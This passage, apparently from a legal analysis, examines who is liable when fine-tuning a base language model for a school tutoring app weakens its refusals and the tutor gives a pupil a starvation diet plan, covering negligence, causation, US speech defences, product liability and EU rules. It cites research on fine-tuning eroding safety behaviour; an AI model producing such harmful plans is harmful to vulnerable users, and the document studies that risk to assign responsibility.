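|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | $105,000 | Yes |
| Repair only lowers the rate to 19.7% | 24 | $48,000 | Yes |
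| Fine-tuning raises the rate only from 5.1% to 6.9% | 3.6 | $7,200 | No |
| Same small rise, but 2,000 dangerous requests | 36 | $72,000 | Yes |
| One harmful answer in 1,000 causes an injury | 53 | $10,500 | No |
| The app has 1,000 pupils, not 20,000 | 2.6 | $5,300 | No |

Qi and colleagues got the 19.7% in the second row, their best result, by mixing safety examples into the training data. The figure matters because a test prevents harm only if the company then repairs the model, adds a filter or holds back the release. Those steps add to the cost of testing, but only if the test finds a problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the small rise in the third row after training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths. That rise is the company's best argument that testing was not worth the money.

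That argument relies on information the company did not have. A court should judge the decision by what the company could have known before release, when a large rise, a small one or none were all possible. If the only possibilities were the large rise and no change, the $15,000 test would have been worth paying for if the chance of the large rise exceeded one in seven. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured a rise of about that size in Llama-3-8B after three rounds of harmless training, so a careful company could not easily have dismissed the possibility.

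The company could also have started with a cheaper test. If the rate had risen to 31.8%, 100 varied questions would have produced about 32 harmful answers, compared with five or six from the original model, which is an obvious difference. If such a test cost $1,500, it would be worth running even if the chance of a large rise were only one in 70. Because a serious loss of safety behaviour is cheap to detect, a decision not to test at all is hard to defend. It is easier to defend a company that ran the small test, found nothing and did not pay for the larger one.

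Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. The formula is useful mainly because it makes each side specify which precaution was missing, what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

### Would a test have prevented the injury?

Even if the company was careless, the family in a civil case must also show that the pupil would more likely than not have escaped injury if the company had taken reasonable care.

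Suppose reasonable care meant testing 60 questions about eating. If the tuned model gave dangerous answers to 5% of such questions, the test had a 95% chance of producing at least one. If the model gave dangerous answers to only 1%, the chance was 45%, and the company could argue that a reasonable test would probably have missed the fault. The family would reply that reasonable care required more questions. At that 1% rate, testing 69 questions would raise the chance of detection to 50%.

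The company might also say that the pupil would have found a starvation diet elsewhere. This is a serious argument, because the internet has plenty of them. The family can reply that the untuned model would have suggested talking to a parent or a doctor, and that a plan from the school's own tutor influences a 14-year-old more than a stranger's web page does. The chat log, the pupil's search history and the testimony of friends would probably matter more on this question than any research paper.

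Whether the fine-tuning caused the harmful answer is a separate question. If a model's harmful rate rises from 5.5% to 31.8%, fine-tuning caused about 83% of its harmful answers, assuming that it did not make the model safer on any request. If the rate rises from 5.1% to 6.9%, the share is only 26%, so these averages alone could not show that fine-tuning was the more likely cause.

Instead of relying on averages, the parties can put the pupil's question to both versions of the model a few hundred times, with the original instructions and settings, and count the answers that contain a plan. Few injury cases allow such a direct experiment. It is possible only if somebody kept the exact weights and settings, so a family suing over a hosted model may have to act before the host retires it.

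The outcome of that experiment may matter less for the app company than it seems. Even if the original model would have produced the diet plan too, the company still sold its app to schools without checking it. The base developer has much more at stake in the outcome.

### Does fine-tuning break the link to the base developer?

A base developer can be a factual cause of the injury, because without its model there would have been no tutor, but courts do not hold every factual cause liable. An *intervening cause* is another party's act that comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury. If that act was so unforeseeable or so independent that the defendant should no longer answer for the result, it is a *superseding cause*, and the defendant is not liable.

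Qi and colleagues in effect called fine-tuning a superseding cause when they suggested that it may break the causal link. Their suggestion depends on the original model being safe, which is not always the case, since GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out some harmful requests before any fine-tuning. The base developer probably meets this condition for the pupil's question, at least if its model refused reliably.

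Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley thought that a third party might be a superseding cause, and that it may make more sense to hold that party liable the more it modifies the system, including by fine-tuning. But their example was someone who deliberately tricks a model into producing abuse and then directs it at vulnerable people on social media. A tutoring company that trains a model on patient explanations of fractions, by contrast, is doing what the supplier expected. Even in the abuse example, they thought it could be argued under negligence law that the original developer should have taken more precautions.

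Foreseeability is the main weakness of the base developer's defence. Qi and colleagues pointed out that Meta's guide for Llama-2 suggested fine-tuning the model for custom products, and that OpenAI advertised improvements customers had achieved by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also gave OpenAI their results before publishing them. In their experiments, Llama-2 became less safe even at the batch size and learning rate Meta officially recommended. A developer would struggle to call a customer's fine-tuning unforeseeable if the customer had followed the developer's own instructions.

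To show that the base developer was careless, the family has to show that the risk was foreseeable and name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. This is easier if the developer hosted the fine-tuning, because it could have tested the fine-tuned model, mixed safety examples into the training or compared the model's refusals before and after. A host that already runs safety tests could give the customer the model's scores from before and after fine-tuning with little extra work.

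The publisher of an open-weight model has fewer options. It could test how well refusals survive a few typical kinds of fine-tuning, or supply training code that adds safety examples by default. Qi and colleagues also proposed licences that require a tuned model to pass set safety checks before release, but admitted that such terms are hard to enforce. The publisher could also warn customers, and the discussion of warnings covers whether it must. If the publisher had taken these steps and the app company had ignored them, the family's case against the publisher would be weak.

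Publicity about the risk also helps the base developer. The more widely known it is that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the less excuse the app company has for not testing, and the developer can say that it reasonably relied on a business customer to do so. That is a good reason for a jury to give the app company the larger share of blame, but a weaker reason to release the developer from liability altogether, especially if it knew that many of its customers were small and did not test.

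The argument that fine-tuning breaks the causal link is strongest when a customer deliberately removes a model's refusals or uses it in a way the developer prohibited. If the customer fine-tunes the model as the developer suggested and it accidentally loses some refusals, a court is more likely to ask which precautions each company should have taken.

### The school

Schools owe their pupils reasonable supervision, but courts usually limit this duty to when pupils are in the school's care. The pupil used the app in the evening, probably at home. The family could answer that the school chose the app and set the homework, so its duty included choosing the app with reasonable care.

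Few schools could have discovered the fault themselves, because a teacher who tried the app with a dozen biology questions would have seen a good tutor. A school can reasonably ask the seller whether anyone tested the refusals after fine-tuning, read the answer, and tell pupils whom to talk to about worries the app should not handle. It also has to act on complaints. If another parent had reported a dangerous answer a month earlier and the school had done nothing, the case against it would be much stronger.

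Even then, a US public school may be immune, because state laws protect public bodies from many negligence claims, often including claims about policy choices such as which software to buy. Exceptions vary by state, and private schools generally lack this protection.

The app company may also be liable for what it told the school. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley cite *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a California case in which former employers gave a school administrator misleadingly positive references. Another school hired him, he sexually assaulted a student, and the court allowed the student to sue the former employers for negligent misrepresentation. By analogy, a company that assured schools its tutor was safe for children, without having checked, might owe damages to a pupil harmed by the tutor, even if the pupil never saw that assurance.

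### Sharing the blame

More than one defendant can be liable for the same injury, and in most states the jury assigns each a percentage of the fault. Suppose the damages are $200,000 and the jury assigns 65% to the app company, 20% to the base developer, 10% to the school and 5% to the pupil. In most states the pupil's share would reduce the award to $190,000, but in a few, a plaintiff who was at all careless recovers nothing. Courts compare a child's conduct with that of a careful child of the same age and experience, so a 14-year-old's share might well be zero.

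Suppose the app company is bankrupt and uninsured. The family would collect $60,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, but could collect the whole $190,000 from the base developer in a state with full joint and several liability. This is one reason a family would sue a large base developer even if the app company was much more careless.

### Does a company answer for its chatbot's words?

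All of this assumes the app company is responsible for what its tutor tells a pupil. Companies have disputed this, mostly without success. The best-known decision comes from Canada, whose negligence law, like that of the United States, grew out of English law. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this.

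In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

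This was a small-claims decision about money, and it does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care without examining how anyone had built or tested it. To find a breach, a US court would normally want evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Misrepresentation also fits the diet plan poorly, because the plan could injure the pupil without containing any false statement.

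A German court has gone further on attribution. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop repeating false claims, made in its AI search summaries, that linked two publishers to subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they used new wording and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users know they should check such answers, but the court held that a user's ability to check does not excuse the speaker.

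The Munich court granted an interim injunction under a rule that does not require fault, so its decision was not a negligence ruling. It awarded no damages. The court also relied on the fact that only Google could influence its AI service and the algorithms behind it. In the tutoring case, the base developer and the app company share that influence, so the court's reasoning does not settle how to divide responsibility between them. Google was preparing an appeal in June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

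A German case from Hamm is closer to the app company's position, because the defendant was a business using a chatbot to deal with its own customers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that Hamm's higher regional court held a medical practice liable for false statements by its website chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The claim was for unfair competition, and the ruling was not final in June 2026. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the practice had permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

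Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) goes too far in concluding from these and two other German rulings that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. On 1 June a Berlin court declined to attribute AI search summaries to the search engine, partly because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin approach closer to the traditional European distinction between content providers and intermediaries. That approach would probably not help the tutoring company, because its app writes its own answers under its own brand and does not claim to summarise anybody's website.

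Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it holds a company responsible for the writers it hires. A US employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer itself was careful, so this rule might make the app company liable even if it had tested thoroughly. Under ordinary negligence, the company would not be liable in that case, because even if the AI's answer counted as the company's own, the family would still have to prove that the company took too little care.

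### Speech defences in the United States

A US defendant can also argue that the law protects the tutor's answer as speech. One basis is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 protects a website from many claims over its users' posts.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley concluded that Section 230 will usually not cover text that a model composes itself. A system that only quotes existing pages has a better claim to immunity, and one that retrieves pages and paraphrases them falls in between. The diet plan is new text, so the app company's claim is weak. Its own training data may weaken the claim further. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley thought a company that hires people to write training answers looks more like one creating its own speech.

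On one view, a company that only hosts someone else's model probably has immunity, while the model's creator may not. The base developer could try to claim immunity too, by arguing that the diet plan is the app company's content. But the statute treats anyone responsible even *in part* for creating information as its provider, so both companies could count as providers of the plan.

Later rulings have generally not favoured the Section 230 defence, though these two are preliminary. In *Bouck*, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling is not binding and that the court had not yet examined the facts. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claims about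 addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, sees a shift in how plaintiffs frame their claims. The pupil's family would do better to argue that the company failed to test its product than that it published a diet plan.

The other basis is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts have often refused to hold publishers liable for careless mistakes in books. In one case that Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley cite, the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for depicting a deadly mushroom as edible. A court made a rare exception when it allowed a claim over a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had admitted that it intended to assist criminals. If courts applied the same rules to the tutor, proof of carelessness might not be enough to make anyone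 liable.

There are good reasons to treat the tutor differently from a book. Some of the book cases depend on publishers owing no general duty of accuracy to strangers, but the tutoring company sold its app for use by schoolchildren, and the app answered one child's question about that child's own body. Courts have also begun to doubt that a chatbot's output is speech. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

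Disclaimers helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 defamation case. A Georgia court found that the company's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. The court also treated OpenAI's extensive work to reduce false answers as evidence that the company had not been negligent, according to Quinn Emanuel. That reasoning would help a tutoring company that tested and repaired its model. A disclaimer would help it much less, because a warning that answers may be inaccurate does not protect a child from an effective starvation plan.

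Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley worried that the law could discourage such work, since a company that corrects harmful answers also creates evidence that it knew about them, but they noted that the same work may count as reasonable care. For the tutoring company, the evidence of care should usually outweigh the evidence of knowledge, because the research already makes the general risk hard to deny. The test results become dangerous to the company if it finds starvation plans in them and releases the app anyway.

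US courts are now considering negligence claims over injuries linked to chatbots. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes lawsuits that combine negligence with product liability and wrongful death. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of these suits, which concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling was procedural and concerned overlapping state court cases. OpenAI also both trains and runs ChatGPT, so the suit is unlikely to settle how to divide fault between a base developer and a company that fine-tunes its model.

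## Product liability: when the altered model is a defective product

Unlike negligence, product liability depends on what a company sold, so even a careful company may have to pay for a defective tutor. Courts have long had rules for products that contain another company's parts and for products changed after sale. Both are relevant to the tutoring case because the app company changed another company's model and then built it into its own product.

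### What makes a design defective

Under US law, an item has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its maker's design, as when a bottle has a hairline crack. A product has a *design defect* if the design itself is flawed, and therefore every item has the defect. Missing or inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.

The lost refusals look like a design defect, since every pupil's tutor has the same weights. Many states judge designs by the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

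The distillation method that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested gives the family good evidence of an alternative. It kept Llama-3-8B about as safe as the original model, with little loss of performance on its training tasks. The app company can reply that the test requests were not children's questions, and that the method was too new when it designed the tutor. It would find that harder to say about a lower learning rate or a filter suited to children.

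Other states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's highest court chose this standard in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). It favours the family, because no parent expects a biology tutor to give a 14-year-old a starvation plan. It is also harder on a company that tested the product sensibly but missed the fault. Such testing is a good defence in a negligence case, but it has little bearing on what parents expected.

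A court would probably treat the fault as a design defect, because the model's weights are what the company's chosen data and settings produced. The family could still argue that it was a manufacturing defect, because the company meant its tutor to refuse dangerous requests and the model it released did not match that intention. If this argument worked, the family would not have to prove that a better design existed.

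### When a component maker is liable

Section 5 of the Restatement makes a component supplier liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, the component is defective and its defect causes the harm. In the second, the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes that product defective, and that defect causes the harm. The second can apply even if the component itself is not defective.

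The rule protects suppliers of sound, general-purpose parts. A bolt maker, for example, isn't expected to study every machine that uses its bolts. According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier does not substantially participate merely by building a part to the customer's specifications or giving technical advice about it.

Which model counts as the component matters greatly for the base developer, because the base model refused the pupil's question and the tuned model did not. A developer that only published weights supplied the base model, while a host that ran the fine-tuning also supplied the tuned model.

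### When a later change frees the original maker

An older Restatement, from 1965, imposes strict liability only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change" in its condition. Courts developed this idea into the *substantial-modification defence*, under which a maker is not liable if someone else's later change made a safe product dangerous.

One of the best-known cases is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), from New York. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a 17-year-old worker's hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, despite evidence that it knew about the factory's practice. The court reasoned that a manufacturer need not design against a customer who deliberately defeats a safety feature.

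The same court limited that defence in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court let the claim go ahead because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposely built the forklift to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn about such a change even if it is not liable for the design.

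Many other states give more weight to whether the maker could have foreseen the change. The Restatement (Third) similarly treats foreseeable alterations as relevant to whether the maker should have chosen another design.

A customer who deliberately removes a model's refusals resembles the factory in *Robinson*. The tutoring company is harder to classify, but it is more like a machine owner who fits an attachment as the manual describes and does not notice that this has loosened the guard. Because the base developer built the model for customers to change, I expect its defence that the customer altered the product to be weak in states that emphasise foreseeability and uncertain in New York.

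### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), has tested some of these rules on a language model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, where the app's founders had earlier developed a language model called LaMDA. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence, so the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In May 2025, it let nearly all of the claims continue.

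The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would rule out product liability. US courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they disagree about whether online platforms are products. The Florida court treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

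That division is a problem for the pupil's family because a diet plan consists of words. Their best approach would be to define the defect as the missing refusals and the lack of a filter suited to children. Garcia made a fairly similar complaint, that users could not exclude indecent content. The app company would answer that refusing is also a choice of words, and the order does not settle that point.

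The claim against Google bears more directly on base developers. The court held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and supplied computing power that the app could not have existed without. The court found these allegations enough to plead that Google was liable as a component maker. It contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker did not count as substantial participation.

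Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Its alleged ties to the app were unusually close, since most base developers have never met most of the companies that use their models. Google had employed the founders before they left to start Character.AI, and it rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

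An app company that downloads open weights receives the developer's actual model, not merely similar technology, which the court excluded. But a developer that publishes weights and a tuning guide is less involved in the finished product than a supplier that designs seats with a carmaker. The family would probably have to show that the base model was itself defective.

A host that trains the tuned model, keeps its weights and produces every answer has a role much closer to the one Garcia alleged for Google. The family may not need to prove substantial participation, because the host supplies a model that has already lost its refusals. The host's best defence is that it built the model to the customer's specifications, but this is weaker if the host chose the training method, since the customer never specified a loss of refusals.

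The case ended without resolving these questions. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, as the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports, and the court documents did not disclose the terms. The order shows that a component claim against a model's developer can survive an early challenge, but not that such a claim would win at trial.

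### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would set federal rules for these questions. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. In late August 2026, the tracking site PolicyRisk still listed its status as "introduced". The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would let an injured person sue a *developer* over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the claim over a dangerous defect would not require proof of carelessness. A *deployer*, someone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or for others, would be liable as a developer if they make a "substantial modification", or if they intentionally misuse the system and this causes the harm.

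A deployer substantially modifies a system if it deliberately changes the system in a way that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and the change alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. The tutoring company deliberately fine-tuned the model on tutoring dialogues, even though it did not intend to remove the refusals. But a base developer that sells fine-tuning or publishes a guide to it has anticipated that customers will fine-tune the model, so the tutoring company would not have made a substantial modification.

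On this reading, the app company could be dismissed from the lawsuit. A court would have to dismiss a deployer on request if the deployer had neither substantially modified nor misused the system, and the developer was a party to the lawsuit, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. The family would be left with a claim against the base developer, which could not use the bill's exemption for harm caused solely by a substantial modification.

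A second reading fits the facts better. The bill also defines a developer as anyone who designs or produces an AI system, and its definition of design includes fine-tuning, testing and the choice of training data. The tutor is arguably a separate AI system that the app company designed, which would make the company a developer whether or not it had substantially modified the base model. But this reading would make almost anyone who fine-tunes a model a developer, so the bill's careful definition of substantial modification would matter much less.

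The text could also be harsh on publishers of open weights. They know that some users will deliberately remove the refusals, so a court might find that they reasonably anticipated the removal. The user would still be liable for intentional misuse, but the publisher could lose its exemption. A clearer bill would distinguish changes that a developer invites from abuses that it merely knows will happen.

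Congress has newer proposals too. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Because product liability is mainly state law, the wording of any override could matter a great deal to the family.

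### The EU's new rules

In the EU, the family would rely on a new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

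The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. If the pupil's country is late, the family generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. The national courts would apply their existing law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

If the company first sold the tutor in September 2026, before the new directive's start date, the 1985 directive applies, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software at all. But a later round of fine-tuning could bring the tutor under the new rules. According to the recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles) in the version prepared for signature, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), when a software update substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as newly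 placed on the market at that moment.

The new directive expressly covers software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. However, information is not a product, and the recitals give e-books and media files as examples. The app company might therefore cite *Krone-Verlag* (2021), in which an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

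The newspaper in *Krone-Verlag* is an imperfect comparison because it merely carried fixed text, whereas the tutor's software composed the diet plan in response to a child's question. According to the new directive's recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", which describes the tutor's answer reasonably well. No court has yet applied the directive to a case like this.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. The recitals mention the foreseeable behaviour of children, and add that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning in the app's terms that answers may be wrong would not make the tutor safe.

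The pupil's hospital stay counts as personal injury. So does medically recognised damage to psychological health, which would matter if the pupil developed an eating disorder but didn't need hospital treatment. The recitals describe such damage as certified damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy, so fright or embarrassment would not be enough.

### Whom the family could sue in the EU

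The app company is a manufacturer because it developed the tutor and sells it under its own name. It is liable for defects in the finished product, including those caused by a component it chose to build in. Proving that the base model was already unsafe would do little to reduce this liability, although it could help the company recover money from the base developer.

The base developer is also liable if its component was defective and made the tutor defective. A model that the app calls over the internet can count as a component too, because the tutor could not answer questions without it. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many base developers are, the family can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

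Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Other product safety rules may define what is substantial, and the AI Act has its own test. Where no such rule applies, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk.

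A silent loss of refusals clearly raises the risk, but it is less clear whether the base developer foresaw the change. If its risk assessment covered fine-tuning for education, the tutoring company's work may not be a substantial modification at all. A developer that ignored the possibility could more easily call the change unforeseen, and would then benefit from its own poor risk assessment. The app company is the manufacturer of the tutor either way, so the answer matters less for it.

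If both companies are liable, each can owe the family the full amount. If the school failed to supervise the pupil, that would not reduce what the companies owe, though the pupil's own carelessness might. This is better for the family than the rule in US states where each defendant pays only its own share.

### Proving the defect

The family has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The directive makes this easier, partly by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the family has shown that its claim is plausible. This could include the tutor's test results, its training settings and perhaps access to the weights. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. A company can also ask for evidence from the family, such as the pupil's search history.

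Second, courts must presume a defect, which the family would otherwise have to prove, if the company withholds evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A fluent, well-organised starvation plan is less obvious, because the software did what software of its kind normally does.

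Another presumption fits the family's position better. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the family can rely on the presumption without explaining how the AI system works. A chat log containing the plan, together with evidence that the base model refuses the same question, would help considerably to meet this standard. Once the family has established a defect, the court also presumes causation if the injury is typical of that defect.

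The companies can rebut all of these presumptions, but a company that never tested the tutor would struggle to do so because it would have no results to show. Keeping the prompts, scores and model versions from its tests would give a company at least some evidence to present in court.

### Defences and control over fine-tuning

The directive allows a company to escape liability if it proves one of several defences. Four of them matter here.

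| What the company must prove | Who would use it | How it applies to the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| The defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market | Base developer | Depends on who controlled the fine-tuning |
| Even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect | Either company | Weak, since researchers have published on lost refusals since 2023 |
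| The defect came from the finished product's design or its maker's instructions | Base developer, as component maker | Arguable, because the app company chose the dialogues |
| The defect is in a part that the modification did not affect | App company, as modifier | Weak, because fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour and the company also made the tutor |

The directive lets member states keep or introduce exceptions to the second defence, so some countries may not allow it. The first defence is the most important for the base developer, but a company cannot use it if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control. The directive defines control broadly. A manufacturer has control if it makes a modification itself, authorises or consents to one by someone else, or can supply updates.

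When the base developer hosts the fine-tuning, it modifies the model on its own servers and can replace or withdraw it afterwards, which looks like control under any ordinary reading. The developer could argue that the customer decided what to train on and the developer only ran the job. That argument is more relevant to the defence about a customer's instructions than to the question of control. Even for that defence it has a weakness, because a customer who supplies patient explanations of photosynthesis as training data has not instructed anyone to remove the model's refusals.

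A separate cloud company that hosts the model may be a manufacturer of the tuned component. The base developer may still have control if its agreement with the cloud company authorises fine-tuning. That agreement would also determine whether the developer can supply updates.

The question is harder for models with open weights. A licence that permits modification appears to authorise the tutoring company's changes, and so to put them within the developer's control. The argument that the developer consented is stronger if it also publishes recommended settings for fine-tuning. The directive contains no exception for permission granted to everyone.

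A court would probably want more than a general licence before finding that fine-tuning was within the publisher's control, though the text leaves room for the opposite answer. If a general licence were enough, the rule on modifications outside the manufacturer's control would seldom apply to openly licensed software. The recitals say that a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making this technically possible or by not prohibiting it, and that reasoning could extend to fine-tuning. The publisher also cannot update a copy on someone else's machine.

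### Free models and commercial activity

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some publishers of open weights, such as a university group that releases a model for research. If the tutoring company built that model into its app, the family could sue the company under the directive for a defect in the model, but not the university.

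A large company that gives its weights away has a weaker claim to this exemption. The recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone may freely run, copy, study, change and share, but many model licences prohibit certain uses. Under the recitals, supply can also be commercial without a price, for example when people obtain software in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The recitals do not specify whether supply is also commercial when free weights attract customers to a company's paid services.

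### Is a model defective if its refusals are easily lost?

If the base developer published only the original weights, the family's case against it depends largely on whether the model was already defective when it left the developer. The model refused dangerous requests at that point, so the family would have to argue that it was defective anyway because an ordinary and expected use could remove those refusals.

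Developers promote their models as a starting point for other products, so fine-tuning is a foreseeable use. There is a serious argument that a safety feature is bad if it fails when a customer follows the instructions, as Llama-2's did when fine-tuned at Meta's recommended settings.

Some evidence suggests that models can be built to keep more of their safety behaviour when fine-tuned. In the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Gemma-2-9B lost much less of it than Llama-3-8B did after fine-tuning on the same harmless tasks. A family could present Gemma as a reasonable alternative design that was already on the market. But the models differ in many ways, and nobody has shown which differences protected Gemma's refusals. In the EU, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

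The developer can also say that it sold a general-purpose component and that buyers are responsible for what they make with it. Every safety feature fails under some modification, and no known training method preserves refusals through all kinds of fine-tuning, though Vishnubhotla and colleagues found little or no loss of refusals in several experiments on school subjects. If a model is defective whenever some harmless dataset weakens its refusals, a court might have to call most models on the market defective.

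US courts that require an alternative design would therefore ask for a practical training method, available when the developer released the model, that would have kept this refusal in place. The sturdier safety training of Qi, Panda and colleagues is a start, but they tested it mainly against deliberate attacks, which differ from fine-tuning on 50 million tokens of tutoring data.

The family's case is easier to make against a host, because the alternative design can be a better fine-tuning procedure and need not be a base model that withstands every customer's data.

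In the EU, the family could add that courts must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A model made for fine-tuning arguably fits that description. The developer would reply that the passage is about systems that keep learning in use, and that its model did not change after release until another company trained it.

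## The EU AI Act: when the app company becomes a provider

The AI Act gives the pupil's family no right to damages. Public authorities enforce it, and they can act against a company even if its app has never hurt anyone. The Act could still help the family in court, because a breach of its safety rules can trigger the presumption of a defect under the new product liability directive. The rules that bind the tutoring company depend on what it is the provider of.

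In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose AI model from the provider of an AI system, two roles that people often confuse. Here, the model is the base model or a tuned version of it, and the system is the finished tutor with its screens, instructions and filters. A company that supplies a model to another business in the EU is the model's provider, while the business that builds the model into a system and sells it may be the system's provider. The tutoring company can therefore be, and normally is, the provider of its tutor without being the provider of any model.

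### When fine-tuning creates a new model

Under the Act's recitals, a fine-tuned model can count as a new model, but the Act does not specify how much change that takes. According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Systemic risk* is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

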